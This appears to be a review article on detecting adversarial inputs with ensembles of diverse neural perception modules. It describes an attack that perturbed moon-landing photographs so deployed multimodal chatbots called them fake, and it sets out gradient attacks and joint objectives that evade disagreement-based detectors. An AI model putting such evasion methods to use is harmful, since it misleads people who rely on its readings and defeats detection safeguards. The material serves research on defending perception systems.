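# Detecting adversarial inputs with ensembles of diverse perception modules

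## Adversarial inputs, perception modules and what counts as detection

An adversarial input is an image, a recording or a sensor reading that somebody has deliberately altered so that a machine learning system gets it wrong. The alteration is usually small and often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied this weakness in deep neural networks for more than a decade, but nobody has found a training method that removes it completely. One proposed remedy is to run several different networks on the same input and compare their outputs. An alteration that fools one network may not fool another, so the system can raise an alarm when the outputs differ.

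The components being compared are perception modules, meaning anything that turns raw input into a label, a description or a list of numbers. Many are encoders, neural networks that output a feature vector, which is a long list of numbers that later components use in place of the image. A multimodal model, such as a chatbot that accepts pictures, usually receives the picture only in this encoded form. An attacker who controls the feature vector therefore controls the information that the rest of the system receives about the picture.

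### One altered photograph

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the pixel values of a famous photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing and asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) whether the event was real. ChatGPT answered that the image was fake. The researchers had used public CLIP-type encoders, which map pictures and captions into one shared space of feature vectors, to adjust the photograph until its vector lay close to that of the phrase "fake news". The attack did not depend on trick wording or on breaking the model's safety training. The researchers did the same to seven more photographs of well-documented events and showed all eight to six deployed models, five times each. The share of answers calling the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

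The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and here it was 8/255. A digital colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Each change is small, but the attacker chooses the direction of every one, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 such numbers.

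Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why this matters using a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input number moves by ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For the image above, that is roughly 4,700 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are similar in size, the typical shift is only about 12 times m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to show the same effect, and their one-step attack based on that assumption worked on a wide range of models.

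The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "looks the same to a person". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect any such limit, but they think a system that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. The limit can also be too generous, allowing changes that mislead people as well as models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes human tests on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes. People misread many of the altered images that the best model got wrong, which suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible target.

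### How a gradient attack finds the change

An attacker can use the network to compute all 150,528 directions at once. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed as the strongest attack of its kind. It uses a loss function L, whose value grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

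The attack starts at the original image plus a random change inside the budget. It computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Then it projects: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. The cycle then repeats from the new image. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

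xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ).

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2, and their hardest test ran 20 steps. A pixel value that starts at its original level and moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit after four steps. The later steps still matter because the best direction for one pixel can change as the others move.

To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead. Zhang and colleagues used a version of this without labels. Over 15,000 steps, they maximised the similarity between the photograph's feature vector and the target's, summed over a set of encoders, so the method isn't restricted to a single network.

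How close this attack comes to finding the worst possible change is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but this remains unproven. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial input exists. Proving that requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the result on a given input.

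Computing gradients requires the network's parameters, which attackers often lack. Zhang and colleagues had no access to GPT-5.4's internals, so they built their images on public encoders and relied on transfer, the tendency of an input made against one model to fool another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse, and networks trained separately on similar data learn many of the same ones. To test this, they nudged each training image towards a wrong class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result. The whole set looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when they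 followed a fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. The architectures that learned most from the fixed-rule set were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer explanation based on the network's internal representations. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap and a push along one disturbs others. Similar training data leads to similar overlaps. In the paper's synthetic models, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of these directions converged. The paper presents this as a complement to the data-based explanation, and the two seem compatible.

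Neither account implies that adversarial examples always transfer. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a plain iterative attack fooled the network it was crafted on 99.6% of the time and seven other ordinary networks between 7.5% and 36.5% of the time. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) cautions that a low transfer rate may only mean that the network used to craft the attack was a poor match for the target.

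### Several readings of one scene

An engineer who wants more than one reading of a scene can pass the same image through encoders with different architectures or training data, in the hope that no single small change to the image will mislead all of them. Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to give one network several copies of the image that have been cropped, compressed or altered with random noise, on the theory that these changes disrupt a finely tuned perturbation but leave a real stop sign recognizable. The system can also use separate sensors or modalities, such as a camera and a laser range-finder, or video and sound. With different encoders or altered copies, every module's input comes from the same image file, so tampering with that file can be enough to attack them all. Separate sensors remove this shared input, though an attacker who can reach both may still succeed.

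In each case the risk is joint vulnerability, meaning that one allowed change can make all the modules give the same wrong answer. If an attacker finds such a change, the modules will not disagree, so checking for disagreement will not reveal the attack.

How the system uses its modules' readings matters as much as how it gets them. It can fuse them, either by averaging the modules' outputs or by joining their feature vectors and training one classifier on the result. Or it can apply a disagreement rule, which compares the outputs and declines to answer when they differ too much. People often call both methods "ensembles", but they behave differently. Suppose three modules classify a stop sign, and an attack makes one of them give 99% to "speed limit" while the other two give 60% to "stop" and 40% to "speed limit". Averaging puts "speed limit" ahead at just under 60%, so the fused system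 is wrong and gives no warning. Comparing the top labels flags the image. If the two unaffected modules instead gave 95% to "stop", averaging would produce the right answer and the car would carry on, while the comparison would still flag the image.

In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained on handwritten digits. Attacks on the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, and attacks designed against a single member still produced 87.9%. These error rates are discouraging for averaging, but they don't show how often the twelve networks disagreed, which is what an alarm would use. A separate test in the same work bears more directly on disagreement. When a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial input, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network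 and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points.

A disagreement rule also needs a measure of difference and a threshold. A detector can check whether two labels match, but feature vectors from two encoders generally lie in unrelated spaces, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The designer has to convert both vectors to a common form, such as labels, text descriptions or similarity to a shared list of captions.

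### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may send queries or work from a stand-in model, as in the moon-landing case. An adaptive attacker, with or without the parameters, knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, point out that even a black-box attacker may know the defence is running and lack only its exact parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly states that any convincing test should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

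The principle comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can work it out by subtraction. The designer of a disagreement alarm would therefore assume that the attacker knows the threshold and which modules are running, but not which random crop the system will draw next.

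Requiring an alarm to work against an attacker who knows about it may look harsh, but tests against unaware attackers tell us very little. Some defences stop standard attacks only by making the gradients useless, and the adversarial inputs still exist. An alarm based on disagreement between modules has a more specific problem. An attacker unaware of it will target one module and ignore the rest, which is when the modules are most likely to disagree. An adaptive attacker will add the other modules to the loss function.

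### What counts as detecting an attack

The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector flags. A missed attack is an altered input that causes a wrong answer and isn't flagged. Lowering the disagreement threshold reduces missed attacks but raises the false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge a detector by either measure alone.

The usual score for a system that always answers is robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still handles correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. It measures the worst case for each input because random testing is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion, whereas an attacker searches for the fault deliberately.

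A system that can refuse needs a modified score. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines one that this topic cannot do without. Write f for the whole system, modules and disagreement rule together. It succeeds on an image x with true label y if

- f accepts the unaltered x and labels it y, and
- for every altered version within the budget, f either outputs y or rejects.

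Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of images that meet both conditions. Rejecting everything scores zero, since a rejected clean image counts as a failure. The word "every" makes this much stricter than a detection rate. A detector might flag 95% of the adversarial images in some collection and still score close to zero, if for nearly every photograph an attacker who keeps trying can find one misleading version that slips through. (The same work derives a formal link between detecting attacks at one budget and classifying correctly at half of it.)

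Even this score does not penalize a detector for rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, examined a detector for handwritten digits called CCAT. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images and reached 75.50% robust accuracy with rejection at a budget of 0.4, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some change no larger than 0.02 would make it reject the image. Anyone who can add slight noise can therefore stop such a system from giving answers, and if it is reading road signs for a car, a person then has to take over the driving. Chen and colleagues therefore require correct answers, without rejection, for changes up to some fraction of the budget, and permit rejection only for larger changes. The resulting score is the same as Tramèr's when the fraction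 is zero and the same as ordinary robust accuracy when it is one.

### Adversarial training, the baseline

The main alternative to detection is adversarial training, which tries to make a single network answer correctly under attack. Each training step uses projected gradient descent to find the most damaging changes it can to the current images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way in 2017. It scored 87.3% on unaltered images, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and 45.8% under their 20-step white-box attack. Under seven-step attacks, accuracy was much higher when the attacker knew less about the network. It was 50.0% when the attacker had the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker had an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had received only ordinary training.

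The numbers have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of 98 catalogued CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack, compared with averages of 87.49% and 53.44%. That model is still about six points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%, and it fails on about a quarter of images under attack. Tramèr called adversarial training the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time, so a disagreement alarm has to be justified by comparison with it.

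There are roughly three views on whether a diverse ensemble can detect adversarial inputs. Optimists hold that a change designed to fool one module will usually not fool the others, so disagreement exposes the attack. Sceptics answer that an attacker who knows the ensemble can search for a change that fools every module in the same way, and that such changes generally exist. Others think diversity helps only under certain conditions, such as when the modules share few weaknesses or one attacker cannot reach all the sensors at once. They think designers can and should check those conditions before relying on disagreement as an alarm.

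## The case that disagreement between modules exposes attacks

Optimists point out that a gradient attack follows the worst direction for one particular network, and that a network with different weights usually has a different worst direction. A perturbation tuned to one network should therefore push another towards a different wrong answer or leave it unaffected, and either result would set off a disagreement alarm.

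In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) make the argument in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a network's answer changes from one class to another. Networks with similar boundaries are easy to fool together, so designers should look for networks with very different boundaries. One of their methods cuts every training image into blocks, shuffles the blocks and trains a second classifier on the result. They compared the gradients that would push each classifier from "dog" towards "cat" on the same photograph. After they moved the shuffled blocks back into place, the two patterns looked quite different, yet an attacker would need a single set of pixel changes that fools both classifiers.

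For linear classifiers the size of the effect has an exact formula, which Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive. Suppose the attacker moves an input a distance η directly against the weight vector of the target classifier. The margin by which another classifier, with weight vector w, gets the answer right then shrinks by

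η · ‖w‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. At 60 degrees the other classifier suffers half the damage it would suffer if the two vectors were aligned, and at 90 degrees it suffers none. Beyond 90 degrees the attack makes it more confident in the right answer.

Hsu and colleagues also prove an inequality that applies to any kind of classifier. On a given set of altered inputs, the difference between two models' error rates cannot exceed the share of inputs on which they give different answers. If an attack makes one model wrong on 90% of images and another wrong on 30%, the two must disagree on at least 60% of the images, and an alarm can detect that disagreement.

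The size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. In *Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances*, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained 1,025 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and different random starting weights. They attacked one and showed the altered images to the other 1,024. A one-step gradient attack with a budget of 3/255 fooled its target on 78.9% of the images and the others on an average of 38.3%. A ten-step version raised those figures to 99.4% and 58.9%. In both cases, the inequality implies that the target and an average other network disagreed on about 40% of the images.

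Their third attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed, searches for a small change that produces an error with a chosen degree of confidence. Steinberg and Munro set the confidence high because this helps an attack transfer to other networks. The attack fooled the target on 99.9% of the images and the other networks on 94.1%, which guarantees disagreement on only about 6%. It has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so larger changes may explain part of the difference. Still, the attack transferred this well without using any information about the other 1,024 networks.

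### What independent failures would buy

If an attack fools each of three modules with probability 0.3, and the failures are independent, it fools all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. An alarm that goes off at any difference in labels misses an attack only when all three modules give the same wrong label, so it misses at most 2.7% of attacks. A majority vote is much weaker because it fails whenever at least two modules give the same wrong label, which could happen up to 21.6% of the time.

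If the fooled modules also chose at random among nine wrong classes, all three would be fooled into choosing the same class only about 0.03% of the time. That estimate is too low, because different networks often choose the same wrong class, as Goodfellow and colleagues found. The 2.7% figure is also somewhat low, because an attacker who has a copy of one module will fool it almost every time. The alarm then depends on the other two modules, and the chance that both are fooled is 9%.

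Hsu and colleagues prove a general version for majority votes. Their subject is the Rashomon set, the collection of models that perform almost equally well on a task but may reach their answers differently. Take an odd number k of these models, and assume that each misclassifies an attacked input with probability at most p, where p is below one half, and that the failures are independent. Then

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ (2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

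The quantity in brackets is less than one, so the bound falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. With p = 0.3, it is about 38% for 11 models, 1.2% for 51 and 0.015% for 101. The bound is loose for small ensembles (the exact figure for 11 models is 7.8%), but it is still the strongest theoretical support the optimists have.

The theorem assumes independence; it gives no reason to expect it. The other condition, that p stays below one half for every member, also rules out a common case, since a model that the attacker targets directly will fail far more often than that. Hsu and colleagues give a second bound for models whose failures are correlated, with a correlation of at most ρ between any pair. As the ensemble grows without limit, this bound approaches

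1 / (1 + (½ − p)² / (p(1 − p)ρ)).

For p = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate cannot fall below 34%, however many models are added. With a correlation of 0.01, it could fall to 5%. The true failure rate may be well below these limits, but even a fairly weak correlation removes the exponential guarantee.

Hsu and colleagues tested ten image classifiers that share one encoder but rely on different intermediate concepts. Attacking one of them with a perturbation size of 8/255 cut its accuracy on animal photographs from 97.3% to 44.0%, while the other nine averaged 61.7% under the same attack. Hsu and colleagues call this poor transfer, and switching to another classifier does recover almost 18 points, but the nine classifiers still lost about 36 points even though the attack didn't target them.

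An attacker may also target several models at once. In experiments with small decision trees, the more trees the attack had to fool at once, the less it hurt any of them. The search took exponential time, so the experiments stopped at ten trees. It is unclear how far this result holds for neural networks, where an attacker can simply optimize against the sum of the members' losses.

### Training the members to disagree

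Independence might not arise by itself, so Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, tried to train it in. They trained five networks jointly to minimise

J = Jₑ + λJₐ.

Jₑ is the ordinary classification loss on clean images, averaged over the five members. Jₐ measures how far the members agree on copies of those images with random noise added. For each pair of members, it multiplies the probabilities they give to each label and adds up the products. With ten classes, two members that each put 90% on the same label score about 0.81, and two that put 90% on different labels score about 0.02. λ is the weight on Jₐ.

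Bagnall and colleagues wanted the penalty to push the members' decision boundaries apart while the first term kept their answers on clean images in agreement. The penalty applies even when members agree on the correct label of a noisy image, which seems perverse because light noise rarely changes what an image shows.

The alarm uses rank voting, in which each member ranks the labels from most to least likely, starting at 0. The system adds the ranks for each label and takes the lowest total as its measure of disagreement. If all five members put "cat" first, its total is 0. If three put it first and two put it fourth, its total is 6, and unless another label has a lower total, the system rejects the image because 6 exceeds the CIFAR-10 threshold of 5.

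The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from the share of altered images that the ensemble accepted and its error rate on them. The attacker had all the members' parameters in every row but the last.

| Attack | Flagged | Wrong and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Iterative gradient attack | 48.8% | 50% |
| Iterative attack that also rewards agreement | 27.1% | 49% |
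| DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that alters the label | 42.6% | 35% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the whole ensemble | 68.1% | 30% |
| Carlini–Wagner, unaware of the defence | 6.4% | 47% |

The ensemble flagged 4.6% of clean images but 39.2% of images with harmless random noise, which would be a serious problem for a camera in poor light. Its results were near-perfect against the one-step attack but worse against stronger ones. When the attacker also optimized for agreement between the modules, the ensemble flagged fewer images but classified more of them correctly, so the share of missed attacks hardly changed.

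The last row fits the argument least well. An attacker who knew nothing about the ensemble set off the alarm least often, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The five members were apparently right together on about half of those images and wrong together on most of the rest, even though their training had rewarded disagreement on noisy inputs. Learning to disagree about random noise may not carry over to adversarial perturbations.

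### Altered copies and mixed teams

In 2017 Xu and colleagues proposed feature squeezing, which applies the idea of altered copies to a single network. The system makes simplified copies of the image, for instance by using fewer colour levels or by giving each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood (a median filter). It then compares the network's outputs on the original and the copies, and flags the image if they differ too much.

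Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, tested feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 against eleven attacks, none of which took the detector into account. It caught about 63% of altered images on average, with every image caught from three of the attacks but only 4.1% from one that changes a few pixels by a large amount. No single method of simplifying the images reliably restored the right label against every attack. A small median filter restored it for 89% of the images from that few-pixel attack, but only 38% from a one-step gradient attack.

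Their own system, XEnsemble, combines simplified copies of the image with several networks. On CIFAR-10 it makes three copies of each image (one median-filtered, one rotated by 12 degrees and one smoothed by averaging similar patches) and passes them to the protected network and a team of others. If the outputs agree closely enough, it returns the agreed label, and otherwise it raises an alarm. Averaged over the eleven attacks, XEnsemble gave the correct label for about 87% of the altered images and flagged about 10%, for a total success rate of 97%. The alarm therefore caught roughly three quarters of the altered images that the vote had failed to correct.

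False alarms were a bigger problem on ImageNet, a benchmark of ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. The full system flagged 17.5% of clean images there, and Wei and Liu count those flags as successes in its 90% success rate on clean images.

They recommend choosing the team by its kappa score, which measures how often two networks agree beyond what chance would produce. A lower score means more diversity. Their figures offer little support for this recommendation. Without the simplified copies, three CIFAR-10 teams with average kappas of 0.430, 0.435 and 0.453 had success rates of 87.1%, 79.6% and 83.7%. The first two teams have almost identical scores, but their success rates differ by more than seven points, and the least diverse team had the second-highest success rate. Diversity may well matter, but kappa doesn't seem to measure the relevant kind.

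In all these tests the attacker had full access to the protected network and knew nothing about the rest of the system. Wei and Liu then varied what the attacker knew, using Carlini–Wagner attacks and leaving out the simplified copies. The defence's success rate was 96.2% when the attacker knew only the protected network. It fell to 60.5% when the attacker also knew two of the five other networks, or to 84.2% if the system drew a new team at random for each image. When the attacker knew all the networks, it was 0% with or without the random draw. Wei and Liu suggest enlarging the pool over time so that an attacker never knows every network. The defence then depends on keeping whole networks secret, which is much more to hide than a random number drawn for each input.

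Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea to sound at the end of the 2010s, by comparing the transcripts that several speech recognisers produce from one recording. Their inspiration was multi-version programming, a method for safety-critical software in which separate teams write the same program and the system compares the results. An attacker might alter a recording so that one recogniser hears a command that nobody spoke, but recognisers with other designs and training data should still transcribe roughly what the speaker said. Speech also suits a disagreement rule because every recogniser outputs text, so the results are directly comparable.

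### Detectors from 2026

Attackers have since broken several early detectors with attacks designed for them, so recent work has had to look for stronger forms of diversity. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends a car's camera against printed patches that stop it from detecting objects such as stop signs. The attacker cannot edit the image file, but the patch can be plainly visible and is not limited to small pixel changes.

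AdROD varies its modules in two ways. For every video frame, a generator network turns random numbers into small weight changes, which produce ten versions of one object detector (weight diversity). The same random numbers determine how each version shuffles the pixels within small blocks of its input (functional diversity). Wu and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured how often a patch on a stop sign succeeded without it. In this test, the system kept any object that at least one detector found.

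| Ten detectors with | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of diversity | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Weight diversity only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Functional diversity only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

The accuracy score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false detections. The two kinds of diversity reinforce each other, because if their separate effects had simply multiplied, the patch would still have succeeded about 43% of the time. But the detectors' failures are far from independent. The patch hid the sign from the original detector 72.8% of the time, and ten independent detectors with that failure rate would all fail together only about 4% of the time.

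AdROD then recovers the lost accuracy by measuring how much the ten detectors' scores vary at each location in the frame. Wu and colleagues found that the scores vary a lot around a patched sign and less around an ordinary false detection. The system therefore keeps a low-confidence detection only if it is among the ten in the frame with the most varied scores, and merges the result with the original detector's output. The disagreement thus helps locate the hidden sign, so the car can still stop for it. The method raises clean accuracy to 0.541 and leaves attack success at 19.5%.

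Adaptive attackers who knew the whole design except the random numbers raised the success rate to at most 25.7%. Those who also tried to make the detectors' scores agree did worse. Some of these attacks were weak. Patches optimised against ten sample detectors hid the sign from even the undefended detector in only 22% to 33% of cases, so their failure against AdROD is poor evidence of its robustness. Patches optimised against two sample detectors are a better test because they still worked against the undefended detector about 62% of the time. They worked against AdROD about 25% of the time.

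On a private road, AdROD reduced the average success rate of a printed patch to 2.5%. In a third-party vehicle trial the reduction was smaller, from 75.9% to 31.0% for one patch. Running all ten detectors takes about 13 times as much computation as running one, which limited the system to 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer. A mode that uses less computation starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes. In that mode, the patch succeeded 5.8% of the time on the private road.

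*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) takes several readings from inside a single multimodal model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a layer's activity using a few active features from a large set, here 64 of 32,768. The method picks the 256 features that respond more strongly to a sample of adversarial images than to clean ones, and counts how many of them a new image activates. It flags the image if the count is higher than for 98% of a set of clean images, for a target false alarm rate of 2%.

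The researchers tested the detector on three published attacks, and the best layer depended on the conditions. The layer that passes visual information to the language model worked well on familiar attacks, but much worse when the researchers chose features using an older attack and tested on newer ones. The first layer of the vision encoder still performed strongly in that test. Averaging the counts from three layers made the detector more stable. When the researchers chose features on one kind of image and tested on another, such as everyday photographs and medical scans, the combined detector mostly kept both recall (the share of attacks it caught) and precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks) above 90%. The precision of a comparable method that used the layers' raw activity fell to about 70%.

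This is evidence that one reading can catch attacks that another misses, although the detector adds the readings and never checks whether they disagree. The layers also belong to one network and process the same image, so an attacker with the model's parameters could target them all at once. The three attacks tested predate the detector, and none tries to keep the detector's chosen features inactive. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The researchers used 100 clean images to set the threshold for a 2% target, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest counts.

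## The case that an attacker who knows the ensemble can satisfy every module

Sceptics reply that the independence argument assumes a weaker attacker, one who makes a perturbation for a single module and then checks whether it also fools the others. An attacker who has every module's parameters can treat the modules and the rule that compares them as one function of the pixels, and follow its gradient much as they would for a single network.

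### The joint objective

Suppose K modules receive the altered image x + δ and the attacker wants them all to answer t. Write ℓₖ for module k's loss on the answer t, D for the disagreement score and τ for the threshold that sets off the alarm. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

Σₖ ℓₖ(x + δ, t) + λ · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ),

with no pixel value moving by more than ε. The sum falls as the modules approach the chosen wrong answer. The second term is zero whenever the alarm would stay silent, and λ sets its weight. Some systems contain steps with no useful gradient, such as a majority vote or JPEG compression. The attacker then substitutes a smooth approximation while computing the gradient, and checks the finished image against the real system.

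The penalty term often matters less than one might expect. If every module gives 99% to the same wrong label, the modules already agree, so the first term alone can keep the alarm from going off. This may explain why the ensemble Bagnall and colleagues trained to disagree missed about as many attacks whether or not the attacker rewarded agreement. The penalty is more useful to the attacker when the alarm is a separate network or measures something other than the modules' answers.

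Whether the attacker sums the modules' losses or attacks their averaged output matters. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) points out that an attack on the average can succeed by fooling one member by a large margin, as in the stop-sign example. A disagreement rule would catch that. Suppose two modules give the target 99% and a third gives it 1%. The logarithmic loss of the averaged probability is only 0.41, so the attack can reduce it little further. The average of the three separate losses is 1.54, nearly all of it from the third module, so the gradient still pushes the input towards fooling that module. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends summing the losses for a different reason: the sum is easier to optimise. It reports that this produced more successful targeted attacks in the same number of steps.

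A calculation with linear classifiers shows why extra members cost this attacker so little. Take K classifiers whose weight vectors have equal length and meet at an angle θ, and suppose the attacker must cut every classifier's margin by the same amount. The smallest change that does this, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance, is

√( K / (1 + (K − 1) cos θ) )

times the change that one classifier would require. At 90 degrees, where an attack on one classifier does no harm at all to the others, ten classifiers require a change 3.2 times as large. At 60 degrees they require one 1.35 times as large, and no number of classifiers could push the factor above 1.41. The chance that an uninformed attack fools everyone may fall exponentially as the ensemble grows, but the change that an informed attacker needs grows with the square root of K at most, unless the classifiers' weights actually oppose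 one another. Deep networks are not linear, so the exact factors shouldn't be taken seriously.

Extra members do make the attack somewhat harder. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a search for single perturbations to fool small CIFAR-10 networks on many of 128 images at once, and the number of images fooled fell as the ensemble grew from one network towards ten.

### Ten detectors and three combinations from 2017

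Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten published detectors. For those that used a separate detection network, they built a combined classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", whose score exceeds all the others exactly when the detector flags the input. They then ran their ordinary attack on this classifier, targeting one of the original classes, so any successful input fooled both the original classifier and the detector.

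Feinman and colleagues' detector is the closest of the ten to a disagreement alarm. It runs one network 30 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. It caught 95% of Carlini and Wagner's standard attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack used the extra-class method, and the detector still caught 60% of its images because the disagreement score varied over too wide a range for the optimiser to handle. They then dropped the score from the objective, sampled several fixed versions of the network, and minimised the sum of those versions' losses for one shared target. This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

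That year a Berkeley group asked directly whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combinations:

- Feature squeezing, with its simplified copies of the image.
- An ensemble for handwritten digits, made up of one general classifier and twenty specialists trained on subsets of the classes. The system has full confidence only if the general classifier and every specialist that covers the chosen class agree.
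- Three unrelated detectors run side by side, with an alarm if any of them fires.

The attack succeeded against feature squeezing and against the specialists on every image tested. The table shows the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distance of about 1.74. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

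| Defence | Images | Distance, undefended | Distance, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Carlini and Wagner) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Detector reading inner layers (Carlini and Wagner) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of inner features (Carlini and Wagner) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout disagreement (Carlini and Wagner) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout disagreement (Carlini and Wagner) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
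| Feature squeezing (He and colleagues) | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing (He and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists (He and colleagues) | MNIST | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three merged detectors (He and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Dropout disagreement raised the distance between original and altered CIFAR-10 images about fivefold, far more than any other detector Carlini and Wagner tested on that dataset. They called it the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken", although people still could not see the changes. Density estimation, which checks whether an image's internal features resemble those of training images, helped on digits but was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered images scored as more normal than the originals.

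The feature squeezing result is a problem for optimists about ensembles because this detector measures disagreement directly. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the average disagreement score from 0.225 for the original images to 0.168 for the altered ones. Fooling colour reduction alone had required a distance of 0.945, more than fooling the full combination, which makes little sense unless the search against colour reduction was poor. The distances in the table are therefore upper limits on what a capable attacker needs.

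He et al. suspected that the merged detectors were so easy to evade because attacks transfer between detectors as well as between classifiers. Images made to evade either of the two detectors that use neural networks also evaded the density detector more than 90% of the time, and evaded the other neural-network detector about half the time. Images made to evade the density detector evaded the other two only around 20% of the time. An attacker who concentrates on the two harder detectors will therefore usually evade the third as well.

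### Adaptive diversity promotion

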